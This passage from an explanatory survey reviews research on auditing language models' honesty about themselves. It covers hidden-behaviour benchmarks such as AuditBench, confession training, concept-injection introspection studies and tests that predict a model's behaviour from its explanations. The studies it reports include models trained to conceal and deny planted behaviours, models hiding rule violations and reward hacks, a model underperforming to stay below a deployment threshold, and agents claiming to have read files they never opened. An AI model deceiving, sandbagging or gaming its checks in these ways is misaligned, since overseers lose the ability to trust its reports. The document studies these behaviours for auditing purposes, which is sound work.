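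The researchers first confirmed that the models used their secrets, for instance by asking questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. They told the auditors what kind of secret to look for and allowed them one guess if it was a word or the user's gender, and five if it was an instruction.

Direct questions usually produced either the secret or a refusal, and a refusal contained no clue. The auditors did much better when they supplied the opening words of the model's reply or had it write the user's side of the conversation. These methods revealed the coded instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time, though random guessing would get the gender right half the time. They were much less effective for the secret word. Information from inside the model also helped with the instruction and the gender, but less than these methods did.

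AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour.

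The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one other tool. It investigated each model 16 times per set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many automatically generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
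| Chat and many simulated user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat and many replies with supplied openings | 51.6% |
| Chat and a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Success rates differed widely between the models. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admissions. It succeeded in 22.2% of investigations of the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. In that group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

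Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often an auditor would wrongly accuse a model without one. Allowing ten guesses also makes the task easier than requiring a single verdict.

### How much asking helped

The models rarely admitted their behaviours, but some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, were visible in ordinary replies. The auditor could identify these without relying on anything the model said about itself, so the 35.5% success rate for chat does not measure how often the models told the truth about themselves.

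Behaviours that appeared only in particular situations were harder to find. Through chat alone, the auditor rarely discovered that one model was always positive to Anthropic's researchers. When the auditor could also have the model write user messages, many of the simulated users said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor therefore compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

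The models often admitted their behaviours readily before the researchers trained them not to. Their later silence therefore resulted from that training and does not suggest that they could never describe the behaviour.

But the change meant to make models more honest often led them to confess to faults they did not have. The auditor wasted time investigating these false confessions, which helps explain why it did worse with this tool than with chat alone.

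### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report honestly on its own answers. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a prompt, it was asked for a confession, a separate report in which it listed the instructions its answer should have followed, stated whether it had followed them, and noted any uncertainties. A second model scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the answer. The first model could therefore admit to cheating without losing the reward it had gained by cheating.

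Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess, so it understates how often the model concealed a violation. In one of the 12 tests, the model confessed to less than half of its violations, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The article also gives combined results for five tests of hallucination, which means presenting invented information as fact:

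| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to 95.3%. Among the responses they cover, the model did not confess to about 7% of its hallucinations and falsely confessed to about 21% of its sound answers. More than a fifth of its confessions were false. Someone using confessions to find bad answers would miss few of them but would also have to check many sound ones.

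OpenAI attributes almost all the missed violations to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. The judge did not need to know in advance whether the answer broke a rule, so the model could conceivably learn to deceive the judge as well. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is easier. If a real solution to a programming problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, cheating earns more reward. In the confession, denying the cheat might also fool the judge half the time, but an admission that points to the code used to cheat is easy to verify and should succeed more often.

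In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write the required word count after each sentence, whatever its real length. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they still became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

The argument is weaker when a false denial is hard to detect, because a model gains little by admitting a violation if the judge nearly always accepts "I followed every instruction". A model could also confess to something minor and leave out something worse, which the judge would then have to find itself.

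Confessions also reveal more about what a model did than about why. In one test, the model had a reason to answer badly because the prompt said a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. Training appeared to worsen confessions on this test. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay below the threshold. They consider these cases borderline, but the missing reason is what someone asking why the model answered badly would want to know. In tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitoring system often did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning.

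### Trained and unplanned concealment

A secret that researchers train into a model may be easier to find than one that arises unplanned. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without adding unrelated conversations, which left patterns in the models' internal activity that made the secret word unrealistically easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrow training may change only a small part of a model, while a behaviour that emerges during ordinary development could be spread more widely through it.

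In another respect, the trained models may be harder to audit than a model that developed a bad habit by accident, because researchers taught them specifically to withstand questions. Yang and colleagues selected 339 examples in which coding agents backed down when challenged, so the examples do not show how often agents back down.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied concealment that researchers had not created. They used Chinese models that often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. The models sometimes answered correctly, which suggests that they had learned the facts. The researchers wrote 90 test questions and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model.

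When the researchers asked a censored model to judge whether its own answers were false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Perhaps its developers had trained it to avoid certain facts but not to defend its false answers afterwards. Other methods, such as further training on unrelated examples of honesty, made the model's answers more truthful, but none eliminated the falsehoods.

Censorship is a more realistic test than a secret invented for an experiment, but it is still deliberate. The agents that claimed to have read unopened files are closer to an unplanned case, since their tasks didn't give them a secret to protect or tell them to deceive. It is less clear that they were concealing anything, because they may not have used the record of opened files in their input when writing the report. An auditor could ask the agent afterwards to list the files it had opened. If the list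 was accurate, the agent could have written a truthful report from the information it had.

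## Model reports about states inserted into the network

A log records what an agent did, but not the computation inside the model that led to it. To check a model's report about its own internal activity, an auditor needs ground truth from inside the network. Researchers can create it by inserting a known state while the model is running. They then ask the model whether it notices anything. The prompt stays the same, so someone who saw only the text could not detect the change.

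### Adding a concept to a running model

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. The activations depend on the token and the text before it, and later layers use them to predict the next token.

Lindsey looked for a pattern in these numbers that stood for a particular word. The method was to give a Claude model the prompt "Tell me about bread", record the activations just before the reply, and subtract the average activations for other words. The result is a direction, a list of numbers describing how the activations for bread differ from the rest. An invented example with three numbers shows the calculation:

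| | Activations |
|---|---|
| "Tell me about bread" | 5, 1, 2 |
| Average for other words | 3, 1, 4 |
| Direction for bread | 2, 0, -2 |

To inject the concept, software multiplies the direction by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activations at one layer. At strength 2, it would add 4, 0 and -4. The model then continues from the altered activations.

The researcher knows exactly which numbers the software added and where, but is less certain what they represent in the model, because the direction for bread may also represent a related concept, such as breakfast. Lindsey acknowledges this limitation.

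### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness has four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the model describes its internal state correctly.
- **Grounding:** the description depends on the state, and would change if the state were different.
- **Internality:** the state influences the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers something about the state before putting it into words, for example that it contains an unexpected thought.

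The last criterion is meant to exclude true answers that the model could give without recognizing anything about its state. Suppose a researcher injects "love" and asks what the model is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about", as it would for almost any answer, and the injection would then make "love" the most likely next word. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model detected an injected thought at all, because an injection that makes the model more likely to write "love" does not directly make it more likely to answer "yes".

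To test for internality, Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept. A model that writes about bakeries for three sentences and then reports a thought about bread could have inferred that thought from its own text. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote the injected word "amphitheaters" in the middle of its denial, and only then reported an injected thought.

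Lindsey concedes that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

### Detection and false alarms

Lindsey tested nine released Claude models with 50 concepts, injected at different layers and strengths. The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts and that some trials would be controls with no injection. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. Opus 4 also did well. The other models had lower rates, which did not closely follow their general ability.

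In 100 control trials, the released models never reported an injection. At the 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%. Without control trials, the detection rate would mean little. For example, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Google's Gemma 3 27B, before the training that turns it into a chatbot, reported an injection in about 40% of injected trials and 42% of controls.

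Opus 4.1 did best when Lindsey injected the concept about two-thirds of the way through its layers, at strength 2 or 4. It often failed to report weaker injections. Stronger ones could overwhelm it. For example, when "dust" was injected, it described a speck of dust as if it were there. The strongest injections produced garbled text.

Lindsey tested whether an injection makes a model more likely to answer "yes" in general by injecting the same concepts before unrelated questions to which the model normally answered "no". "Yes" answers did not increase. The model might also claim a detection because doing so lets it mention the concept. But when the prompt let it discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

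Explaining the experiment in the prompt seems to matter a great deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. The table gives their rates at the best layer for each measure, counting only coherent answers, and two results for Gemma from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. "Refusals removed" means the researchers suppressed the internal direction associated with refusing requests.

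| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

Lederman and Mahowald also used stricter controls for a bias towards "yes". They injected concepts into Qwen and asked it whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" as often as when asked about itself. At one of the better layers, it answered "yes" in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

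Control trials without an injection cannot reveal this bias, because the injection causes it. At the better layers, the models still reported injections into themselves more often than they agreed with the false statements, so the bias does not explain the whole effect, though it probably accounts for some of the 53.9%.

### A real disturbance and an invented explanation

When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". If the models had partly recognized the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models could detect something unusual without identifying it. The paper compares this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice a real effect and then make up its content.

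In another test, the researchers put the concept word into the model's earlier reply, so that it had answered "Bread." instead of "Ok." This raised the rate of correct naming more than the rate of detection at every layer, which suggests that naming and detection depend on different processes.

Lindsey found a similar mixture of real and invented content in an experiment closer to an ordinary request for an explanation. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Injecting the concept of bread into the activations for the earlier sentence made the model more likely to accept the word as intended, but injecting it after the answer did not.

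The claim "I meant to say that" therefore depended on the model's earlier internal state, although the researcher had planted it. The model also gave a false reason for why bread had come to mind, so confirming one part of the reply would not justify trusting the rest.

### Reporting where the disturbance is

Scoring free-form answers takes a judge, usually another model. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided this by asking the model where they had injected a concept. They listed ten words in the prompt and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with that word's label or with "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own reply as a clue.

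The labels were digits, letters or number words, in normal or shuffled order. Averaged over the six versions, the results were:

| Model | Correct position | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. But the averages combine very different results. With shuffled digits, Llama reported a position in 87% of trials that had no injection.

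Two controls tested simpler explanations. When a listed word was replaced with the concept word and no activations were changed, the models named that position at most 11% of the time. Injecting random directions of the same size did no better, and the models reported a position about as often as with no injection, or less often. Zou and colleagues took these results as evidence that the models responded to the content of the injection, not just its size.

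This result conflicts with Lederman and Mahowald's account, but the comparison was uneven. Zou and colleagues searched each model's vocabulary for the 300 concepts it located best, and did not select the random directions in the same way. Their result shows that some concepts are much easier to detect than random disturbances, though this may not be true of concepts in general.

To find the parts of each model that produced the answer, they then studied attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They ran each prompt with and without an injection and swapped the outputs of selected heads between the two runs.

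A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, called gate heads, affected whether the model reported anything. Replacing these heads' outputs during an injected run with their normal outputs raised the share of "none" answers from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in Llama and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. The reverse swap made models report positions when nothing had been injected.

One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, helped select the position. In one test, the gate heads received outputs from an injection at one word, and the router heads received outputs from an injection at a different word. The models named the router heads' word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%.

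These swaps are good evidence of grounding, because changing the internal signals changed the reports. They also suggest that the models don't automatically report a location signal. The models often answered "none" when the router heads carried the location but the gate heads had their normal outputs.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed that the location of an injected pattern is easy to find from a model's activations. They injected patterns into one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify which one. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. Later in training, the model's accuracy reached 89.6%.

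The classifier succeeded 37% of the time even on an untrained network with random weights, compared with about 11% by chance. A strong disturbance therefore leaves a trace in such a network whether or not the network can examine itself. The trained model might only have learned to read this trace. It succeeded 89.6% of the time when the researchers injected a pattern four times the size of the typical activations at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they injected one of the same relative strength six layers later.

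### The case against calling it introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that a model could detect injections without monitoring its own states. For example, a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed some size. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on its internal state, but the program would not need any representation of itself.

To test whether models were detecting injections specifically, the researchers added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt, "You are obsessed with X". Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had appeared to detect real injections, often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt, the models still could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart, so their reports could have come from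 a general sensitivity to anything odd.

Another objection is that injected states are unnatural. Models do not encounter them in training or ordinary use, so success with injections does not show that models can report the states behind their usual answers. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku explained that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation, with no state injected, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found that it did not match this explanation.

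That explanation fails the accuracy criterion. It probably fails the grounding criterion too, since a model reciting the schoolbook method would give the same explanation whatever method it used internally.

A model that reports an injected thought about bread may still be unable to explain why it recommended one loan applicant over another. Lindsey thinks the results may come from several narrow mechanisms rather than a general ability to inspect internal states.

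Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection requires a causal process linking an internal state to an accurate report of it. Many apparent self-reports have no such link, including Gemini's account of reading its poem aloud. Injection experiments provide evidence of this link, so they meet the requirement better than most chatbot conversations. But the definition is looser than Lindsey's because it lets a model infer its state from its own text. Gemini correctly reported a low temperature this way, which satisfies Comșa and Shanahan's definition but fails Lindsey's internality criterion. Part of the dispute is therefore about how to define introspection rather than what the models did.

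### Replies to the sceptics

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly is a form of introspection if the report is grounded, stays internal and is not a direct translation of the disturbance. Singh and colleagues allow that a genuine monitor could detect a state without identifying its source. Their test therefore undermines the claim that models identify injections as injections, but it does not rule out self-monitoring, and they do not claim that it does.

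*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers evidence against the simplest explanation, that some concepts push the model towards "yes". If a single push were responsible, adding a pattern and subtracting it should have opposite effects. But for 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported a detection both when the researchers added the difference between the two patterns and when they subtracted it. They traced detection to internal features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that would produce the answer "no".

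They also found that models learned to distinguish injected trials from controls when developers trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when developers trained them on good examples alone. Rubin and colleagues' model could locate an injection without this later training, so detecting and locating an injection may depend on different abilities.

Models may sometimes fail to report an injection because of how they answer rather than because they lack information. In trials where Qwen and Llama denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in controls. Later layers suppressed the difference. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found signals of detection in several open models. Including a document about introspection in the prompt improved accuracy for Qwen-32B but reduced it from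 75.2% to 37.9% for Llama-70B.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, answers the objection about unnatural states by training models to report on states that occur in normal operation. Some models divide each layer into sections called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Geiping asked questions such as "Which expert did layer 17 rank highest for the word 'cat'?" One model had 256 possible answers, and software could check its answer exactly. The choice of expert doesn't appear in the text, yet models learned to report it without losing other abilities.

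This is a better match for the states an auditor cares about, but the models needed training to do it, and an expert's number is not a reason for an answer. Atkinson and colleagues come closer to that question with evidence that choosing and reporting can use some of the same parts of a model. Tang and colleagues' work is a warning about this kind of training, since a model can learn to report a signal correctly by relying on something that usually accompanies it.

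The injection experiments support, at most, the conclusion that some reports about inserted states are grounded. They do not support trusting a model's explanation of an ordinary answer, and Opus 4.1's invented reason for saying "bread" is evidence against trusting such explanations.

### A state that changes choices but goes unreported

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models would report an injected state that affected their behavior. Earlier researchers had found a direction in open models that separated descriptions of pain from those of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. Ferrara injected this direction into Qwen2.5-32B and gave the model a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% when Ferrara injected the direction for sadness.

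In the main experiment, Ferrara injected these and other directions into three models while they carried out neutral tasks, then asked whether anything had changed. The models could choose pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional influence or nothing. Because an injection can change the wording of a model's answer, which might reveal the state, Ferrara repeated each question with the altered answer in the conversation but no injection. Anything a model could report only with the injection must have come from its internal state.

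Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials with an injection, and the two smaller models almost never did. Llama 3.1 8B named pain in only one condition, where it did so in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 when it had only the text. Keeping the injection active while the models answered made little difference at about the strength the earlier researchers had used.

A simple classifier could still distinguish pain from sadness in the models' activations at least 98% of the time. After further training, the smaller models learned to report the state correctly on every task in a separate test set.

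Qwen still did not name pain when Ferrara used a version with the trained habit of denying feelings removed. It shifted towards reporting a non-emotional influence in every condition, including those with no injection. This suggests that the habit does not explain Ferrara's result, even though suppressing refusals had made Gemma report many more injections.

The largest model in Ferrara's study had 32 billion parameters, and more capable models may report such states more often. But when these models didn't report a state, that was no evidence that it was absent or had no effect. An auditor who had only asked the models would have missed the cause of the deleted photographs.

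## Predicting a model's behaviour from its explanations

Auditors can also test explanations by checking whether they help an observer predict the model's behaviour. This doesn't require planting a cause or looking inside the model. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old patient has heart disease, and its explanation lists age and chest pain as the main reasons. Someone who has read the explanation should be better at guessing the model's prediction for a similar patient who is 45. The auditor has an observer guess that prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it, and runs the model on the second patient to check the guesses. Over many such pairs of patients, the improvement in the observer's accuracy measures how much the explanations reveal about the model's behaviour.

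In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and found that every model's explanations helped predict its behaviour.

### Calculating the gain

The researchers used seven public datasets. In six, the model had to make a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has diabetes, an employee will quit or a person earns more than $50,000. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about which group of people a vehicle should hit. Software turned each record into a short description.

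For the six ordinary datasets, the researchers paired each record with another real one that differed in at most two features. They avoided invented edits, which can produce implausible patients. They also avoided distant cases, where predicting the model's answer requires knowing its beliefs about the world. For example, an explanation that a hummingbird outweighs a pea does not help an observer predict whether the model will answer that a pea outweighs a dollar bill.

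Five language models acted as observers and made predictions for 1,000 pairs from each dataset. The researchers then calculated a normalized gain, which is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, the observers were right 71.18% of the time without the explanations and 81.44% with them. The gain is about 10.3 percentage points out of a possible 28.8:

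(0.8144 − 0.7118) / (1 − 0.7118) = 0.1026 / 0.2882 ≈ 0.356

The explanations therefore reduced the observers' errors by about 36%. A score of 0 would mean they made no difference, and a negative score would mean they made the predictions worse. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalized gain from 11.0% to 36.5%.

No explanation could have raised Qwen's score to 100%, because the model sometimes gave different answers to the same question. The researchers used repeated answers to estimate that an observer who always knew Qwen's most likely answer would score 77.8%.

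Larger models did not always explain themselves better. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalized gain rose with every increase in size, from 11.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 35.6% at 32 billion. Gemma 3 improved from 17.5% to 36.5% between 1 and 4 billion parameters, then levelled off. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 33.8%. The researchers suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability.

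### How much came from the model's own explanation

The gain also depends on the observer. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the two best observers, improved by about 5 points, while the other three improved by 11 to 12. Normalized scores differ less, at about 24% for the two best observers and 33% to 36% for the others.

One reason is that the observers expected too many changes. Without an explanation, they predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. A firmly argued explanation might have this effect just by making the answer seem settled, even if it gives the wrong reasons.

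To find out how much the source of the explanation mattered, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. This comparison covered the three best models in each family:

| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
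| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, but the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The observers therefore mostly learned sensible reasons why any model might give that answer.

A model's own explanation can sometimes help observers predict its behaviour when another model's explanation would mislead them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers asked both models about a similar employee with longer service and more education, they disagreed. All five observers predicted the model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

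Mayne, Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that outsiders lack. But a model that generally treats short service as a warning sign might decide and explain on that basis, without access to how it made this particular decision. A closely related model might then explain the answer just as well. The researchers did not test this, because they took substitute explanations only from other model families.

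### Do models predict themselves better than others can?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested privileged access by having two models compete to predict one of them:

1. They recorded how Llama 3.1 70B responded to many prompts.
2. They fine-tuned Llama to answer questions about those responses, such as "What would be the second character of your response?"
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same questions and answers about Llama.
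4. They tested both models on new kinds of prompts, without letting them write out any reasoning.

Llama predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's responses correctly 31.8% of the time, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. Additional training examples did not close the gap. When the researchers reversed the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own responses and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's.

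The researchers suggest that a model computes its response internally and then extracts the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Computing a response in this way would not show why the model would give it.

The advantage disappeared on a question closer to the causes of an answer. The researchers trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer in response to hints or follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

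Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no advantage. They tested 21 open models without extra training. They measured which of two sentences, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", each model gave a higher probability, then asked the model which sentence was better English.

A model with privileged access to itself should give answers that match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. However, Song and colleagues point out that some advantage is expected even without such access, because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. They therefore included models trained in the same way from different random starting points. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers tended to match the other's probabilities, but models' answers matched their own probabilities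 no better than similarity alone would predict.

The researchers found the same when models chose the next word in a text. This held even for random sequences of words, where knowing the right answer could not explain any agreement between models.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Binder and colleagues also found that models predicted themselves poorly before training, about as well as always guessing the most common response. Their positive result came after they trained models to predict themselves, whereas Song and colleagues tested models without such training.

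The two studies disagree about what the positive result means. Song and colleagues object that Llama may have predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did only because GPT-4o is a very different model. Researchers could test this by training a near-twin of Llama to predict Llama's behaviour, then comparing the two models' predictions on prompts where they respond differently, but neither study did so.

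Later evidence is also mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that trained models explained themselves better than other models did, even when those models were more capable. But when Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their past behaviour, a separate model with the same record predicted the rest of their behaviour better than they did, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19. Averaging other models' behaviour predicted it better still, with a correlation of 0.53.

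### Asking what would change the answer

An auditor can ask a model what edit to the question would have changed its answer, then make that edit in a new conversation, instead of using an outside observer.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with seven models and three simple tasks. In one task, a model judged from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers asked about all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each answer.

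| What the models were asked for | Change altered the answer (income task) | Change was the smallest possible (all tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| The smallest change | 36.3% | 14.9% |

When the models could make any change to the input that would change their answer, they usually succeeded, but often by changing more than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 was asked to describe a house it would value at more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house allowed 46% of the time. That would change the answer, but the user would not learn how much size mattered. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to get a different answer.

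Random variation does not explain most of the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed changes failed with every wording. The arithmetic was not too hard for the best models either, since o3 could always pick the closest of four examples. In the 30 samples of written reasoning that the researchers read from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never tried to predict its own answer. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate on one task only slightly, from 21.4% to 23.3%.

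*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications of them would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The 2025 study had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success.

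The tasks may account for this. Replacing "terrible" with "great" will change almost any model's judgement of a review, so a model can succeed by understanding English well. The researchers measured how close each edit was to the original text, but they could not check whether a smaller edit would have worked.

Asking the models to identify their reasons before editing made their explanations more plausible but less accurate. The edits more closely matched the evidence that people had marked as important, but they changed the models' answers less often.

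In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked models the simpler question of whether removing a hint would change their answer. Qwen3-8B almost always said yes, whether or not the hint had mattered. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always said no when the hint was a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a dispute. Because the replies varied so little, they were not much use to an auditor trying to tell when a hint had mattered.

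The researchers then trained the models on the results of thousands of experiments with ordinary conversations. In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after an edit renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". After training on such results, Qwen3-8B said yes for 82% of the influential opinions and wrongly said yes for 9% of the others. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation, were 67% and 12%.

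When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same results about one of them, the two predicted that model's behaviour equally well, so this improvement does not require privileged access. Training models to write full explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak observers predict the models' behaviour but misled strong ones, because their confident claims about edits were often wrong.

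### Useful but incomplete

An explanation can improve predictions and still leave out an important cause. Suppose a model's judgements about heart disease depend on age, chest pain and a doctor's opinion included in the prompt, but its explanations mention only age and chest pain. An auditor tests 100 related cases, with these invented results:

| What differs in the related case | Cases | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Normalized gain |
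|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age or chest pain | 90 | 65 | 83 | 72% |
| The doctor's opinion | 10 | 5 | 2 | -60% |
| **All cases** | **100** | **70** | **85** | **50%** |

The overall score of 50% is higher than any model's in the 2026 study, but the explanations hide the doctor's influence and mislead observers when the doctor's opinion changes. The score would have been 72% if the auditor had never varied that opinion.

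A planted-hint test is like the second row alone, because the related case is the same prompt without the hint. So models can do well on prediction tests with ordinary medical and financial records and still often fail to mention a hint that changed their answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that hint tests will become uninformative as models improve and hints stop changing their answers. In Young's experiments, hints still changed at least a fifth of every model's answers, although those models were weaker than the current best models.

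In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that helped an observer predict the models' other answers. Training raised the observer's score by 35 points when the observer predicted answers to the same question without a hint, on a measure that balances missed influences against false alarms. The observer's accuracy on ordinary related questions rose by only 2 points. The improvement on hints did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one.

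Ordinary cases can reveal what an explanation omits if they vary the right detail. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men, although its explanation would have led observers to expect it to continue straight.

Across the tested models, the normalized gain averaged 6.0% on the moral dilemmas and 42.8% on the diabetes data. For Gemma 3 12B it was -30.4% on the dilemmas, meaning that its explanations made observers' predictions less accurate. But the researchers found no general pattern of explanations concealing sensitive causes. In the income task, explanations that misled all five observers were no more common when the related person differed in sex, race or age, though they were more common when education differed.

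An explanation can help an observer predict a model's behaviour even when it names the wrong cause. A model might base its income predictions on education but cite occupation in its explanation. Since education and occupation often go together in real records, an observer who relied on occupation would still predict the model's outputs better than without the explanation. To expose the error, the auditor would need to test the observer on pairs of people with the same occupation but different education, and score those cases separately.

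## Explanations of the ads in ChatGPT

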